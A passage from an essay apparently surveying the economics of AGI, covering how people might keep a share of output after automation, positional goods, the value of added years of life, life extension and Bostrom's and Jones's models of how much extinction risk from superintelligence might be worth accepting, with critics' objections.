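Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could keep a large share of output once they had lost their economic role. Governments now depend on taxes from workers, and firms depend on people as employees and customers, so both have a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, who could no longer put pressure on it by striking. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* makes a similar argument and adds that AI would strengthen whoever already held power.

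Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Absolute disempowerment could happen if AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. A society could therefore meet the affluence standard for a time and later fall below it.

There is some evidence against this pessimism. Trammell and Ho point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026) that nearly every developed country already makes large payments to the elderly, the disabled and the destitute, although employers place little value on their labour, so support does not depend only on a person's usefulness. But most voters have elderly relatives and expect to grow old themselves, while the owners of robots might feel no such connection to everyone else.

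Trammell and Ho compare ways of making the claim more secure:

- **Basic income** gives everyone cash and depends entirely on the government continuing to pay.
- **A sovereign wealth fund** owns shares on the public's behalf and distributes the returns. It can go on collecting dividends from a firm that moves abroad.
- **Universal basic capital** gives the shares to individuals, who can also vote as shareholders.

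A government can stop payments by changing a budget, but it would have to seize property to take back people's shares. That is a good reason to prefer ownership, although people may sell their shares unless the law prevents it.

The blogger Beren doubts that even ownership would keep people in control. Europe's landowning aristocracy entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and firm control of politics, yet lost its dominance within one or two centuries, often peacefully. New firms in new industries made most of the gains, and owners of existing wealth struggled to invest in all of them. Beren expects humanity to lose power to AI systems in the same way.

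People who lose ground in this sense can still get richer. Suppose total wealth doubles ten times, and people lose a tenth of their share to AI systems at each doubling. They end up with 35% of the total but about 360 times as much wealth as before. Beren also thinks living standards would probably rise during such a transition.

Beren's argument depends on AI systems being able to keep what they earn. If the law gave all their earnings to people, ownership would only shift from some people to others, as it did from landowners to industrialists. Such a law might become hard to enforce once AI systems managed most firms. The LessWrong post *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* suggests that owners could also lose control through laws and financial arrangements too complex for them to follow.

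### Which speed is better for distribution

Early in the transition, many people could lose their jobs before output had risen enough to compensate them easily. In the earlier case where AI does all cognitive work, output rises by 19% and workers who had earned a third of GDP lose their jobs. Replacing their pay in full would take 28% of the new output. If output rose tenfold, the same payments would take about 3%.

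This favours a fast transition, because the difficult years would pass sooner. In the slow takeoff described earlier, output takes about 14 years to rise tenfold and only doubles in the first eight. Workers would also lose their jobs in different years, so at any one time the unemployed might be a minority with little influence. If most people lost their jobs at once, they would have the votes to demand support.

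A slow transition gives governments more time to set up shared ownership, which takes longer than paying cash. In 2020, the United States sent out pandemic payments within weeks of passing the law. Alaska created its oil fund in 1976 and paid the first dividend in 1982, and Norway passed the law for its fund in 1990 and made the first deposit in 1996. Both governments had a steady income from oil and little foreign competition for it.

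The speed of automation also affects wages. Restrepo finds that wages change smoothly if a shortage of compute holds back automation, because workers can move to other tasks gradually. If compute is plentiful and each new algorithm immediately takes over a task, some workers' pay drops suddenly while others briefly earn a premium. Thompson and colleagues expect high costs to delay automation in many fields. They cite an estimate that, for some computer vision tasks, employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

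On balance, a slow transition is better for distribution, provided people secure their claims early. Workers can strike for a share in the new capital while employers still need them, but they lose that power as automation advances. If people spend a slow transition arguing about each round of job losses, they could end up worse off than after a fast one, because they would endure more years of insecurity and still own nothing.

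Kulveit and colleagues warn that people may put up little resistance to a gradual loss of influence because rising output hides it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted AI progress. A pause or setback would give people more time to act.

### Goods that machines cannot multiply

Even with a secure income, people could not all have everything they wanted. The most obvious limit is land. There are about 1.25 hectares of habitable land for each person alive, but many people want to live in the same places, near work, friends or the sea. Better transport and taller buildings would help, though the best locations would remain scarce.

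Scarce land also affects what a transfer can buy. If land and other natural resources kept 5% of a tenfold output, their rents would rise tenfold. Someone still living on today's average income, who spends 5% of it on land now, would need half of it for the same plot. Sharing the rents equally would solve this, because each person would receive half of today's average income, enough to pay for the plot. Trammell and Patel note that a land tax has the further advantage that owners cannot move land abroad.

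The economist Fred Hirsch gave the best-known account of a broader limit in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He separated material goods, which better technology can make more plentiful, from positional goods, which are fixed in number or lose value as more people get them. A country cottage is less peaceful once others build nearby. A degree helps less in applying for a senior job when every applicant has one.

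Hirsch argued that as people satisfied their material wants, they would spend more of their income competing for positional goods. Each person might gain by trying harder, but they could not all get ahead, just as a crowd gets no better view when everybody stands on tiptoe. Growth could therefore leave people frustrated, because they expected it to bring them advantages that only a few had enjoyed before. This is close to Keynes's point about relative needs, but Hirsch added that competing for rank uses up time and money.

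In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom considers how people might live when technology can do almost everything for them. He accepts that people could still want higher status however much they had, since not everyone can be above average. He adds that continued population growth could eventually use up any surplus. He also discusses games and other activities in which people who no longer need to work set goals for their own sake. Games could also ease competition for status, because someone who ranks low in one could rank high in another.

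Human attention is limited by the number of people and the hours in a day. If everyone wanted two hours a day of another person's undivided attention, everyone would have to give two hours as well. People might accept a machine's attention instead, and Restrepo asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a far better artificial one were always available. Thompson and colleagues reply that some services are valuable because a person provides them. Sports fans, for example, want to watch people struggle and succeed.

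If people spent a constant share of their income on services such as human company and live performances, labour's share of income would never fall to zero. Those services would stay expensive while manufactured goods became almost free. Korinek and Suh similarly find that reserving enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, could keep wages growing after machines became able to do those jobs.

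Computing power is different because factories can make more of it. Korinek and Suh expect it to earn very high returns after a sudden advance in AI, then ordinary returns once supply catches up. It would still have a price, since a chip being used for medical research can't be used for entertainment at the same time. More compute would also do little for people using it against each other, as when both sides in a lawsuit hire better AI lawyers.

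Defenders of post-scarcity can reply that the usual definition allows such exceptions. A society could meet it while its members still competed for prizes and sea views. People might even spend most of their money on scarce goods because everything else cost so little.

This reply works for prestige and luxuries, but not for scarce goods that are also necessities. If the poor could not afford anywhere to live, a society would fail even the needs standard, however cheap robots made everything else.

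## What an added year of life is worth in a richer world

Years of life are also scarce, and wealth has so far bought people only a limited number of them. AGI might extend lives further by speeding up medical research, but medicine could also advance without it. The value of that advance depends partly on how good life is in the economy where people live their extra years. Economists estimate that value from what people give up to be slightly safer.

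### The price of a small risk

People often trade money against small risks of death, for example when they choose a job or a car. These choices reveal more than asking what people would pay to avoid certain death, since most would pay almost anything. Murphy and Topel (2006), in *The Value of Health and Longevity*, imagine workers who want an extra $500 a year to accept an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of dying at work. Among 10,000 such workers, one more would die each year on average, and together they would earn an extra $5 million. That $5 million is the value of a statistical life (VSL). It scales the money people will give up for a small cut in their risk of death up to one whole life, and doesn't measure what anyone would pay to rescue a particular person.

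Estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) vary widely. Hall and Jones use $3 million in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), and Murphy and Topel use $6.3 million. Trammell reports in *Utility Growth and the VSL* that the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2024 was $13.7 million. Inflation and rising incomes explain part of the spread, but estimates differed by a factor of four or more even in the early 2000s. The method also assumes that workers know how dangerous their jobs are.

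The VSL covers all of a person's remaining years. To value a single year, economists calculate what each year must be worth for the total to equal the VSL, after discounting later years and allowing for the chance of dying before them. Murphy and Topel use this method to value a year at $373,000 for a 50-year-old man who earns $60,000, about six times his pay. Other assumptions give values from $169,000 to $731,000. The value exceeds his pay because he also has free time, and because much of what he buys is worth more to him than it costs.

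### A tenfold rise in consumption

To see what abundance would do to this value, let u(c) be the utility of a year lived with consumption c. Utility here means how good the year is for the person, with death counted as zero. Let u′(c) be the extra utility from one more dollar of consumption. Dividing the first by the second converts the year into dollars, and dividing again by c expresses it in years of consumption:

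value of a year / a year's consumption = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Suppose this ratio is 6 today, and measure consumption so that today's level is 1. The effect of abundance then depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount:

u(c) = 6 + ln c

When utility is logarithmic in consumption, u′(c) × c is always 1, so the ratio of the value of a year of life to annual consumption equals the utility of that year. A tenfold rise in consumption raises both from 6 to 8.3, so each year provides 38% more utility.

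Hall and Jones think extra consumption loses its appeal faster. They describe this with a curvature, γ, the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when consumption rises by 1%. Logarithmic utility has a γ of 1. Hall and Jones use 2, based on research into how people save, invest and work. With the same starting ratio, that gives

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

and the ratio becomes 7c − 1. A tenfold rise in consumption takes the ratio from 6 to 69, but it takes utility only from 6 to 6.9, an improvement of 15%. No amount of consumption could raise utility above 7.

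| Consumption compared with today | Ratio, logarithmic utility | Gain in utility per year | Ratio, γ = 2 | Gain in utility per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 6 | – | 6 | – |
| 4 times | 7.4 | 23% | 27 | 12.5% |
| 10 times | 8.3 | 38% | 69 | 15% |
| 100 times | 10.6 | 77% | 699 | 16.5% |

The ratio can rise much faster than utility because each extra dollar adds less utility as people get richer. When γ is 2, an extra dollar adds only a hundredth as much utility after a tenfold rise in consumption. People would then give up about 0.7% of a year's consumption to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing a year of life, compared with 0.06% today.

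Abundance would therefore greatly raise what people would pay for another year of life, though that year might be only a little better than one now. A year in today's economy provides 72% of the utility of a year in an economy ten times richer if utility is logarithmic, and 87% if γ is 2. So life extension would keep most of its worth even if AGI never arrived, not counting the chance that it lets someone live long enough to see abundance.

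This applies to people who are already comfortable. For someone who consumes a quarter as much, reaching the same level, ten times what a comfortable person consumes today, would make a year 80% better with logarithmic utility and 130% better with γ at 2. The formula with γ at 2 also fails for very poor people. If today's consumption is $60,000, it implies that life is no better than death below about $8,600 a year. Billions of people live on less than that and clearly want to go on living.

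### Health spending in richer societies

If extra consumption loses its appeal while extra years of life do not, people should spend a growing share of their income on health as they get richer. Hall and Jones illustrate this by comparing a third car or another television with an extra year of life. Health care's share of American spending rose from 5.2% in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000, and they calculate that the share that maximizes welfare would probably exceed 30% by 2050. Their estimates range from 23% to 45% depending on the assumptions, and the lowest assumes nearly logarithmic utility.

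All this spending adds little to life expectancy. In their simulations, American life expectancy reaches only about 81.5 years by 2050, because each additional dollar of health care achieves less than the last. People may be willing to pay enormous sums for another year of life that no treatment can provide. Abundance would help more by improving medicine than by letting everyone buy more of today's treatments.

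The evidence that people value life more as they get richer is mixed. Hall and Jones cite two studies in which the value of a statistical life grew about twice as fast as income, as a γ of 2 implies. But within the United States, a person's health spending rises less than proportionally with income. Hall and Jones suggest that insurance hides the effect, since insured patients don't pay the full price of their care.

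The VSL may also grow more slowly than income. Trammell cites an estimate that it rises by only 0.5% to 0.6% when consumption rises by 1%. At that rate, a tenfold rise in consumption would multiply the value of a year by about 3.5, and the ratio would fall from 6 to about 2. Neither formula above allows this, so either the estimate is too low or the formulas leave out something important about how preferences change.

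### The gains from slower ageing

At today's incomes, longer lives are already worth a great deal. Murphy and Topel estimate that longer American lives added about $3.2 trillion a year to national wealth between 1970 and 2000, or about half of average annual GDP. Increased medical spending offset 36% of the gains. For women over 65, the spending increase exceeded the value of the added years, though this calculation ignores improvements in the quality of life.

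Murphy and Topel estimate that even a 1% cut in cancer deaths would be worth nearly $500 billion to current and future Americans. They also find that progress against one disease makes progress against others more valuable, because curing someone's cancer achieves more if they are unlikely to die of a heart attack soon afterwards. The fall in mortality between 1970 and 2000 raised the value of further progress by 18%.

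Treatments that slow ageing itself could reduce many diseases at once. *The economic value of targeting aging* (Scott, Ellison and Sinclair, 2021) compares several ways of improving later life, using a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $11.5 million. One, named after the Struldbruggs in *Gulliver's Travels*, who live forever but grow ever more frail, lengthens life while health declines as fast as before. A 40-year-old would pay about $199,000 for an extra year of life gained this way. Slowing ageing enough to add a year would be worth more, $334,000, because the person would also be healthier in the other years. An extra year of good health within a lifespan of the same length would be worth even more, at least $430,000.

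Later added years are worth less. If slower ageing had already added 29 years, the thirtieth would be worth $190,000 to a 40-year-old, compared with $74,000 under the Struldbrugg approach.

Scott and colleagues estimate that slowing ageing enough to add one year to life expectancy would be worth $38 trillion to the United States, and that adding ten years would be worth $367 trillion. The larger sum is equivalent to $7.2 trillion a year, or about a third of American GDP in 2019. Both totals include the value to people not yet born.

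These figures are probably higher than a real treatment would achieve, because they are based on ageing slowing immediately for everyone and leave out the cost of the treatment. An earlier study valued a 2.2-year increase in life expectancy at $7.1 trillion for people over 51. When Scott and colleagues matched its age group, discount rate and VSL, they still got $21 trillion for a two-year increase. They attribute the remaining gap to the earlier study's assumption that the improvement would arrive gradually. Even the lower estimate would justify a great deal of research, and neither estimate depends on AGI or faster economic growth.

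Such estimates need adjusting for a much richer economy. *The longevity dividend* (2026) gives a formula that multiplies healthy years gained by a fixed sum per year. A fixed sum is reasonable for deciding whether to pay for a drug today, but after a tenfold rise in consumption the sum would be about 14 times as large with logarithmic utility and 115 times as large with γ at 2.

### New goods and better years

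The formulas may understate how much growth improves life, because they treat it as more of the same goods. Nathan Rothschild, an enormously wealthy banker, died of an infection in 1836. He could have bought any quantity of the goods then available, but antibiotics did not yet exist. New goods might therefore raise utility above the ceiling of 7.

Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, try to measure the improvement without assuming a formula for utility. The VSL equals the utility a person expects over the rest of their life, divided by the value to them of an extra dollar. Nobody can observe that second quantity, but interest rates suggest how fast it is falling. If people discount the future by 1% a year and still need only 5% interest to lend, they must expect a dollar to be worth about 4% less to them next year. This gives

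growth of lifetime utility = growth of the VSL + ρ − i

where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future and i is the interest rate.

In preliminary slides from March 2026, Trammell and Jones estimate that the American VSL grew by 6.0% a year between 1940 and 2024, before adjusting for inflation. With ρ at 1% and an average interest rate of 4.7%, lifetime utility grew by 2.3% a year, or sevenfold over the whole period. Another measure of the VSL gives about a fivefold increase. The usual method, which puts consumption into a fixed utility formula, gives only about a doubling.

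If the higher figures are right, abundance could make a year of life much more than 15% or 38% better, provided it brings new kinds of goods. But the result depends heavily on the interest rate, because each additional percentage point lowers annual growth by a point throughout the 84 years. If the correct rate is 4 points above the rate on short-term government debt, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940.

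The timing is also odd, because all the measured growth came before 1980. Lifetime utility then fell by about 0.5% a year, despite all the goods invented since. This may only reflect a change in data sources, from a study of young men for the years up to 1980 to an official government figure for 2024.

Trammell offers other explanations for the large rise before 1980. People may have become more afraid of death for reasons unrelated to how good their lives were, such as losing their belief in heaven. They may also have become more aware of dangers at work. He warns that future goods could lower the VSL if they made extra spending more attractive without making life as a whole much better. People might then care less about safety as they got richer, the opposite of what Hall and Jones predict.

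### Boredom in a very long life

The calculations so far treat every healthy year as equally good, but people might tire of a very long life. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in a 1973 essay that an endless life would eventually become unbearably boring. He thought someone who kept the same character would run out of things that mattered to them, and someone who changed completely might no longer have a reason to want that future.

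Hall and Jones show how to allow for a milder version of this by multiplying yearly utility by a power of the length of life, rather than by the length itself. If the power is one-half, doubling a life from 80 years to 160 raises its total utility by 41% instead of 100%. Each added year is worth less, but its value still rises with consumption in the same way, so health's share of spending still goes up.

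Boredom is a stronger objection to living for thousands of years than to living for an extra ten. New goods and activities might postpone boredom, and people who grew tired of life could stop taking the treatment.

### Pensions, care and population

In an economy that still needs human labour, somebody has to support people who live longer. Suppose everyone works from 20 to 65, dies at 85 and receives a pension of half the average wage. In a population of constant size, pensions take 22% of wages. If people live to 95 and still retire at 65, the share rises to 33%. Raising the retirement age by about seven years would bring it back to 22%.

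Later retirement is possible only if people stay healthy enough to work. Medicine that kept frail people alive would increase the need for nursing, which is hard to automate. *Is Life Extension Today a Faustian Bargain?* (2017) questions whether today's way of extending life is worth its drawbacks, and recommends slowing ageing instead.

Better health may not pay for itself either. *Economic effects of healthy ageing* (2023) cautions that many health measures are worth their cost without saving money. Some are still cheap. The paper cites an estimate that spending $140 billion between 2023 and 2030 on the most efficient measures against chronic diseases could prevent 39 million deaths in low- and middle-income countries. That is about $3,600 per death prevented, using existing treatments and policies.

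Longer lives would also mean more people. With a constant number of births, raising life expectancy from 80 to 90 would eventually increase the population by 12.5%, and the extra people would need homes and energy. But if a country's population was shrinking by 1% a year, this would offset only about 12 years of decline. If women had 1.6 children each, the population would not grow without limit even if nobody ever died. Each generation would be a fifth smaller than the one before, so all later generations together would be four times as large as the present one.

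Full automation would ease most of these problems, because machines could provide the care and workers' wages would no longer have to fund pensions. Without it, a society would have to raise the retirement age or accept higher taxes.

### Longer careers in research

If AI does not supply the researchers that growth needs, longer healthy lives could supply some of them. Many scientists train until about 30, so retiring at 75 instead of 65 would lengthen a career from 35 years to 45. If the same number of people entered research each year, there would eventually be 29% more researchers. Training would also cost less per year of work.

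With the values of λ and φ used earlier, ten extra years of work would raise long-run income by about 9%. Doubling careers to 70 years would raise it by 26%. These are useful gains, but they would only postpone the slowdown in growth. Growth of 1% a year requires the number of researchers to rise by 3% a year, and ten extra years of work would provide less than nine years of that increase.

The gains also depend on whether older researchers remain inventive. Experience helps with problems that need wide knowledge, and treatments that slowed ageing might preserve mental quickness. But the physicist Max Planck thought that new scientific ideas succeed largely because their opponents eventually die. If he was right, longer careers could slow the spread of new ideas, especially if senior scientists kept control of jobs and funding.

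## How takeoff speed changes the case for life extension

Life extension would also give people alive now a better chance of seeing abundance and benefiting from whatever medicine comes with it. How much value this adds depends on how long abundance takes to arrive.

### Surviving until abundance

Suppose everyone faces the same mortality hazard, h, every year. The chance of surviving for t years is then

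S = e^(−h × t)

With a 2.5% annual risk of death, people live another 40 years on average. The table shows their chance of living until abundance arrives, with and without a treatment that halves that risk from now on. The gains come from unrounded figures.

| Years until abundance | Without treatment | With treatment | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 88% | 10 |
| 30 | 47% | 69% | 21 |
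| 55 | 25% | 50% | 25 |
| 60 | 22% | 47% | 25 |
| 100 | 8% | 29% | 20 |

If abundance is close, most people will live to see it without life-extension treatment. The added benefit of treatment peaks when abundance is about 55 years away, then falls because fewer people live long enough even with treatment. If abundance never comes, the treatment has only the ordinary value of a longer life.

Takeoff speed affects the case for life extension only by changing when the affluence standard is met. By the dates worked out earlier, a slow takeoff starting now would meet it in about 12 years, when the gain is 12 points. If AI continues the past pattern of automation, the standard would be met in about 2080, almost exactly when the gain peaks. A fast takeoff starting in 2036 would meet it at about the same time as a slow one starting now, so the gain would be about the same.

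This is only an illustration, since nobody's risk of death stays constant for decades. In rich countries, an adult's risk roughly doubles every eight years, so the next table starts with an annual risk of 0.07% at age 30 and doubles it at that rate. Each cell gives the chance of surviving without the treatment, then with it.

| Age now | 10 years | 30 years | 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 99%, 99% | 90%, 95% | 23%, 48% |
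| 50 | 94%, 97% | 57%, 75% | 0%, 2% |
| 70 | 70%, 84% | 4%, 20% | 0%, 0% |

The treatment now adds most to a 30-year-old's chance of living to see abundance if abundance is about 60 years away. The equivalent wait is about 40 years for a 50-year-old and 21 years for a 70-year-old. If abundance is ten years away, a treatment available today would barely change the 30-year-old's chance of seeing it, but would raise the 70-year-old's considerably.

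Halving the hazard also extends life less in this version. It gives people the death rates of someone eight years younger, which adds about eight years, compared with 40 in the constant-hazard model. Adding several decades would require slowing ageing itself, so that the risk of death rises more slowly with age.

The value of reaching abundance depends mostly on medicine. If a treatment raises someone's chance of living to see abundance by 25 percentage points, and they would then live another 40 years, it adds ten expected years in a rich economy. If each of those years is 15% to 38% better than a year now, as the formulas in the last section imply for a tenfold rise in consumption, the higher consumption adds the equivalent of only 1.5 to 4 of today's years. If medicine by then offered another 1,400 years of life, the same 25 points would add 350 expected years.

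### How quickly AI could improve medicine

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), one of the best-known optimistic forecasts, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicts that once AI surpasses Nobel Prize winners in most fields, it will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, and he thinks doubling it again, to about 150, would continue the trend.

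Amodei bases this on how biology has advanced. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress. The same few scientists often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general. Many of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so many AI researchers could pursue them at once. He thinks they could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

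Amodei concedes that experiments on cells and animals take a minimum amount of time, however clever the experimenter is, and that good data are scarce. The biology writer Niko McCarty thinks these problems deserve more weight, and notes in *Levers for Biological Progress* that human cells divide only about once a day and that inserting new DNA into a cell can take a week. Biologists often cannot predict whether a bacterium given a plant gene will make a working protein from it. One laboratory spent six months discovering that a chemical from a rubber gasket was ruining its experiment.

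McCarty wants cheaper DNA, faster experiments and better measurements, partly so researchers can build a "virtual cell" and run some experiments on a computer. AI would help with this, but it would first need data that nobody has collected yet.

After a drug is discovered, it still has to go through clinical trials. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. If AI made discovery instant, the total would fall only from twelve years to eight, because testing would take as long as before. A reader commenting at Asimov Press argues that today's slow trials are not very relevant to a world that gets a century of science in a decade. That is partly right, since AI might find ways to run trials with fewer patients or less paperwork. But showing that a drug prevents deaths over ten years takes about ten years, unless some earlier measurement reliably predicts who will die. Researchers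 have proposed such measurements for ageing, but confirming them would require long studies.

This affects fast takeoffs more than slow ones. On the slow path described earlier, output takes 12 years to quadruple, which is long enough to discover and test a drug even at today's pace. On the fast path, output quadruples in two years, before most trials could finish, so people might have robots and cheap housing for several years while still dying at nearly the usual rate. A slow path gives medicine more time to keep up, though everything arrives later.

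### Radical life extension and recent trials

The demographer S. Jay Olshansky has long doubted that lifespans can rise much further. In a 2024 paper in *Nature Aging*, he and his colleagues examined mortality since 1990 in the longest-lived populations and found that gains in life expectancy had slowed. They concluded that fewer than 15% of women and 5% of men were likely to reach 100, and that radical life extension was implausible this century unless medicine could markedly slow ageing.

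This is a serious problem for Amodei's appeal to the trend. Much of the twentieth-century gain came from preventing deaths among children and young adults, and few of those are left to prevent in rich countries. If death rates double every eight years of age and halving them adds eight years of life, adding another 75 years would take more than nine halvings, or a more than 600-fold cut in death rates at every age. Curing diseases one at a time is unlikely to achieve that. But Olshansky's conclusion allows for treatments that slow ageing, and Amodei is forecasting that kind of breakthrough. The historical data show that present methods are reaching their limits, but they are much weaker evidence about what new methods could do.

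Recent results are promising in animals but modest in people. In 2025, researchers reported that two drugs, rapamycin and trametinib, together lengthened the lives of mice by about 30%. The PEARL trial, published the same year, gave people low weekly doses of rapamycin for 48 weeks. The drug did not significantly reduce deep abdominal fat, the main outcome, but it appeared safe, and women on the higher dose gained some muscle. The trial was far too short and small to detect any effect on lifespan.

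Narrow AI has already shortened one part of drug development. Insilico Medicine used AI to find a biological target for a fatal lung disease and a drug that acts on it, rentosertib, and says this took about 18 months. The company chose the drug in early 2021 but did not publish results from a mid-stage trial until 2025. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained some lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost a little. The trial had only 71 patients, too few to settle whether the drug works, and larger trials will take years.

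If life expectancy rose by more than a year each year, people who kept up with the latest medicine could in principle live indefinitely, even if no single treatment were enough by itself. Advocates call this longevity escape velocity. Someone might therefore need only an extra decade from today's medicine to benefit from better treatments later, though nobody could know in advance that the trend would last.

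### Bostrom's case for accepting the risk

Superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything, may be the fastest route to that medicine, but some researchers think it could escape control and wipe out humanity. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how much of this risk would be worth taking for people already alive. He compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness, since about 170,000 people now die every day.

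Bostrom supposes that people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. If people would gain only 20 years, 1,400 becomes 60 and the threshold drops to 33%.

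These thresholds compare launching now with never launching. People could also wait while researchers made AI safer. In Bostrom's model, the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying at the normal rate. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the mortality hazard before launch, m₁ is the hazard after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which the risk falls. If it falls by 10% a year, people should launch once it reaches about 19%. The table applies the formula to other cases.

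| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is short when safety improves quickly, because people soon get most of the benefit of waiting. It can also be short when safety improves slowly, because waiting achieves little. In the model, people should accept a 50% chance of immediate extinction if safety work reduces the risk by only 1% a year.

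That result depends on treating a year of life centuries from now as equal to one today. If people discount the future by 3% a year, the best delay in the same case rises from zero to 29 years. With safety improving by 10% a year, it rises only from 9.4 years to 11.3. Bostrom also considers people who value each additional year less than the one before. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and allowing for this makes the best delays somewhat longer. A better quality of life after launch makes them shorter, and if life would be much better, discounting also becomes a reason to hurry.

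His more detailed model separates the time before AGI exists from any pause before people put it to full use. He expects safety research to speed up sharply once researchers can study the actual system, then slow down as they solve the easier problems. In many cases, the best strategy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years. In some cases, speeding up development is best, because safety improves fastest just after AGI becomes available. These results depend on his guess about when safety research will be most productive.

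People of different ages would choose different launch dates. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the formula gives a delay of about 4 years for someone with 20 years left and 13 years for someone with 60. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose.

### Objections to Bostrom's argument

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström's strongest objection is that Bostrom counts only people alive now, although Bostrom's earlier work influentially argued for the importance of future generations. Häggström also thinks the analysis replaces what people want with a calculation about their wellbeing. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority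 of the world's population.

Bostrom openly restricts his analysis to existing people and says that it does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström calls this a kind of deniability and fears that policymakers will take the conclusions literally. Häggström offers no survey to support his view of what people would accept, and Bostrom has no direct evidence that they would accept such high risks.

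Even limited concern for future generations would justify a considerably longer wait before launch. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. If people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of those who come later, they could wait 19.6 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

The model also does not distinguish between everyone dying and most people dying. Bostrom says that x can stand for the expected share of humanity killed. On that reading, a 90% chance of extinction is no worse than a plan certain to kill 90% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept such a plan, so most people evidently care about more than average life expectancy.

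Unequal access weakens the case too. If only a tenth of people received the 1,400 years and everyone else still had 40, the threshold based on average life expectancy would fall from 97% to 77%. The other nine-tenths would bear any added risk and gain nothing.

Other critics point out that some outcomes are worse than death, because people who controlled superintelligence could use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Cryonics, which preserves people's bodies or brains after death in the hope of reviving them, might also let some people wait longer. But nobody knows whether revival is possible, and very few people sign up.

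Bostrom's strong reply to critics who would simply halt development is that pauses can go wrong. Work might move to secret military projects, or better chips might accumulate during the pause and make later progress more sudden. A temporary ban might become permanent. These risks are reasons to design a pause carefully, but they do little to answer objections about consent or future generations.

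### Jones on growth and extinction

Bostrom's argument rests almost entirely on longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones considers how much risk economic growth alone would justify. He first imagines that people can run a powerful AI for as many years as they like. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% but carries a small chance, δ, of extinction. They should stop once a year of life is worth 0.1 / δ times a year's consumption. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about 6 times a year's consumption.

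If δ is 1%, people should therefore run the AI until the ratio reaches 10. With logarithmic utility, that takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the chance of extinction is one in three. If the value of an extra dollar falls faster (curvature γ = 2), it takes 4.5 years and the chance of extinction is 4%. If δ is 2%, the ratio is already too high and people should never switch the AI on.

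Jones then considers a single decision whether to adopt AI permanently, with all the danger at the start. Growth is 2% a year without AI, and the mortality hazard is 1% a year, for an average life of 100 years. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, same mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
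|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies little risk because of the ceiling on utility described earlier. Halving mortality justifies much more risk because that ceiling does not limit the value of extra years. With γ at 2 and no increase in growth, halving mortality would justify a risk of about 26%.

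Unlike Bostrom, Jones counts people not yet born, which can make the model more or less cautious. Giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk towards zero if AI leaves mortality unchanged, but can raise it above 90% if AI halves mortality, because future generations would live longer too. The acceptable risk is this high partly because births continue at the same rate, so longer lives also mean a larger population. Jones checks this with an example in which births are fixed at a million a year and the future is not discounted. Halving mortality doubles the population, and the acceptable risk is close to 50%.

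The model behind these high figures compares AI now with no AI ever, and treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, so the figures should not be taken as advice. Jones himself notes that many people would want to be more careful about extinction.

Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds ordinary growth to the model that lets people switch the AI off. If the economy still grows by 2% a year without AI, people have less reason to keep running it. In one case, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15. Houlden also tests a six-month pause that makes AI 5% or 10% safer. The pause raises welfare in some cases, but more often lowers it slightly by delaying growth. A further test lets people choose the length of the pause. Houlden later found an error in the code for this test, and the corrected version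 favours pausing in more cases.

### Longevity research as a way to buy time

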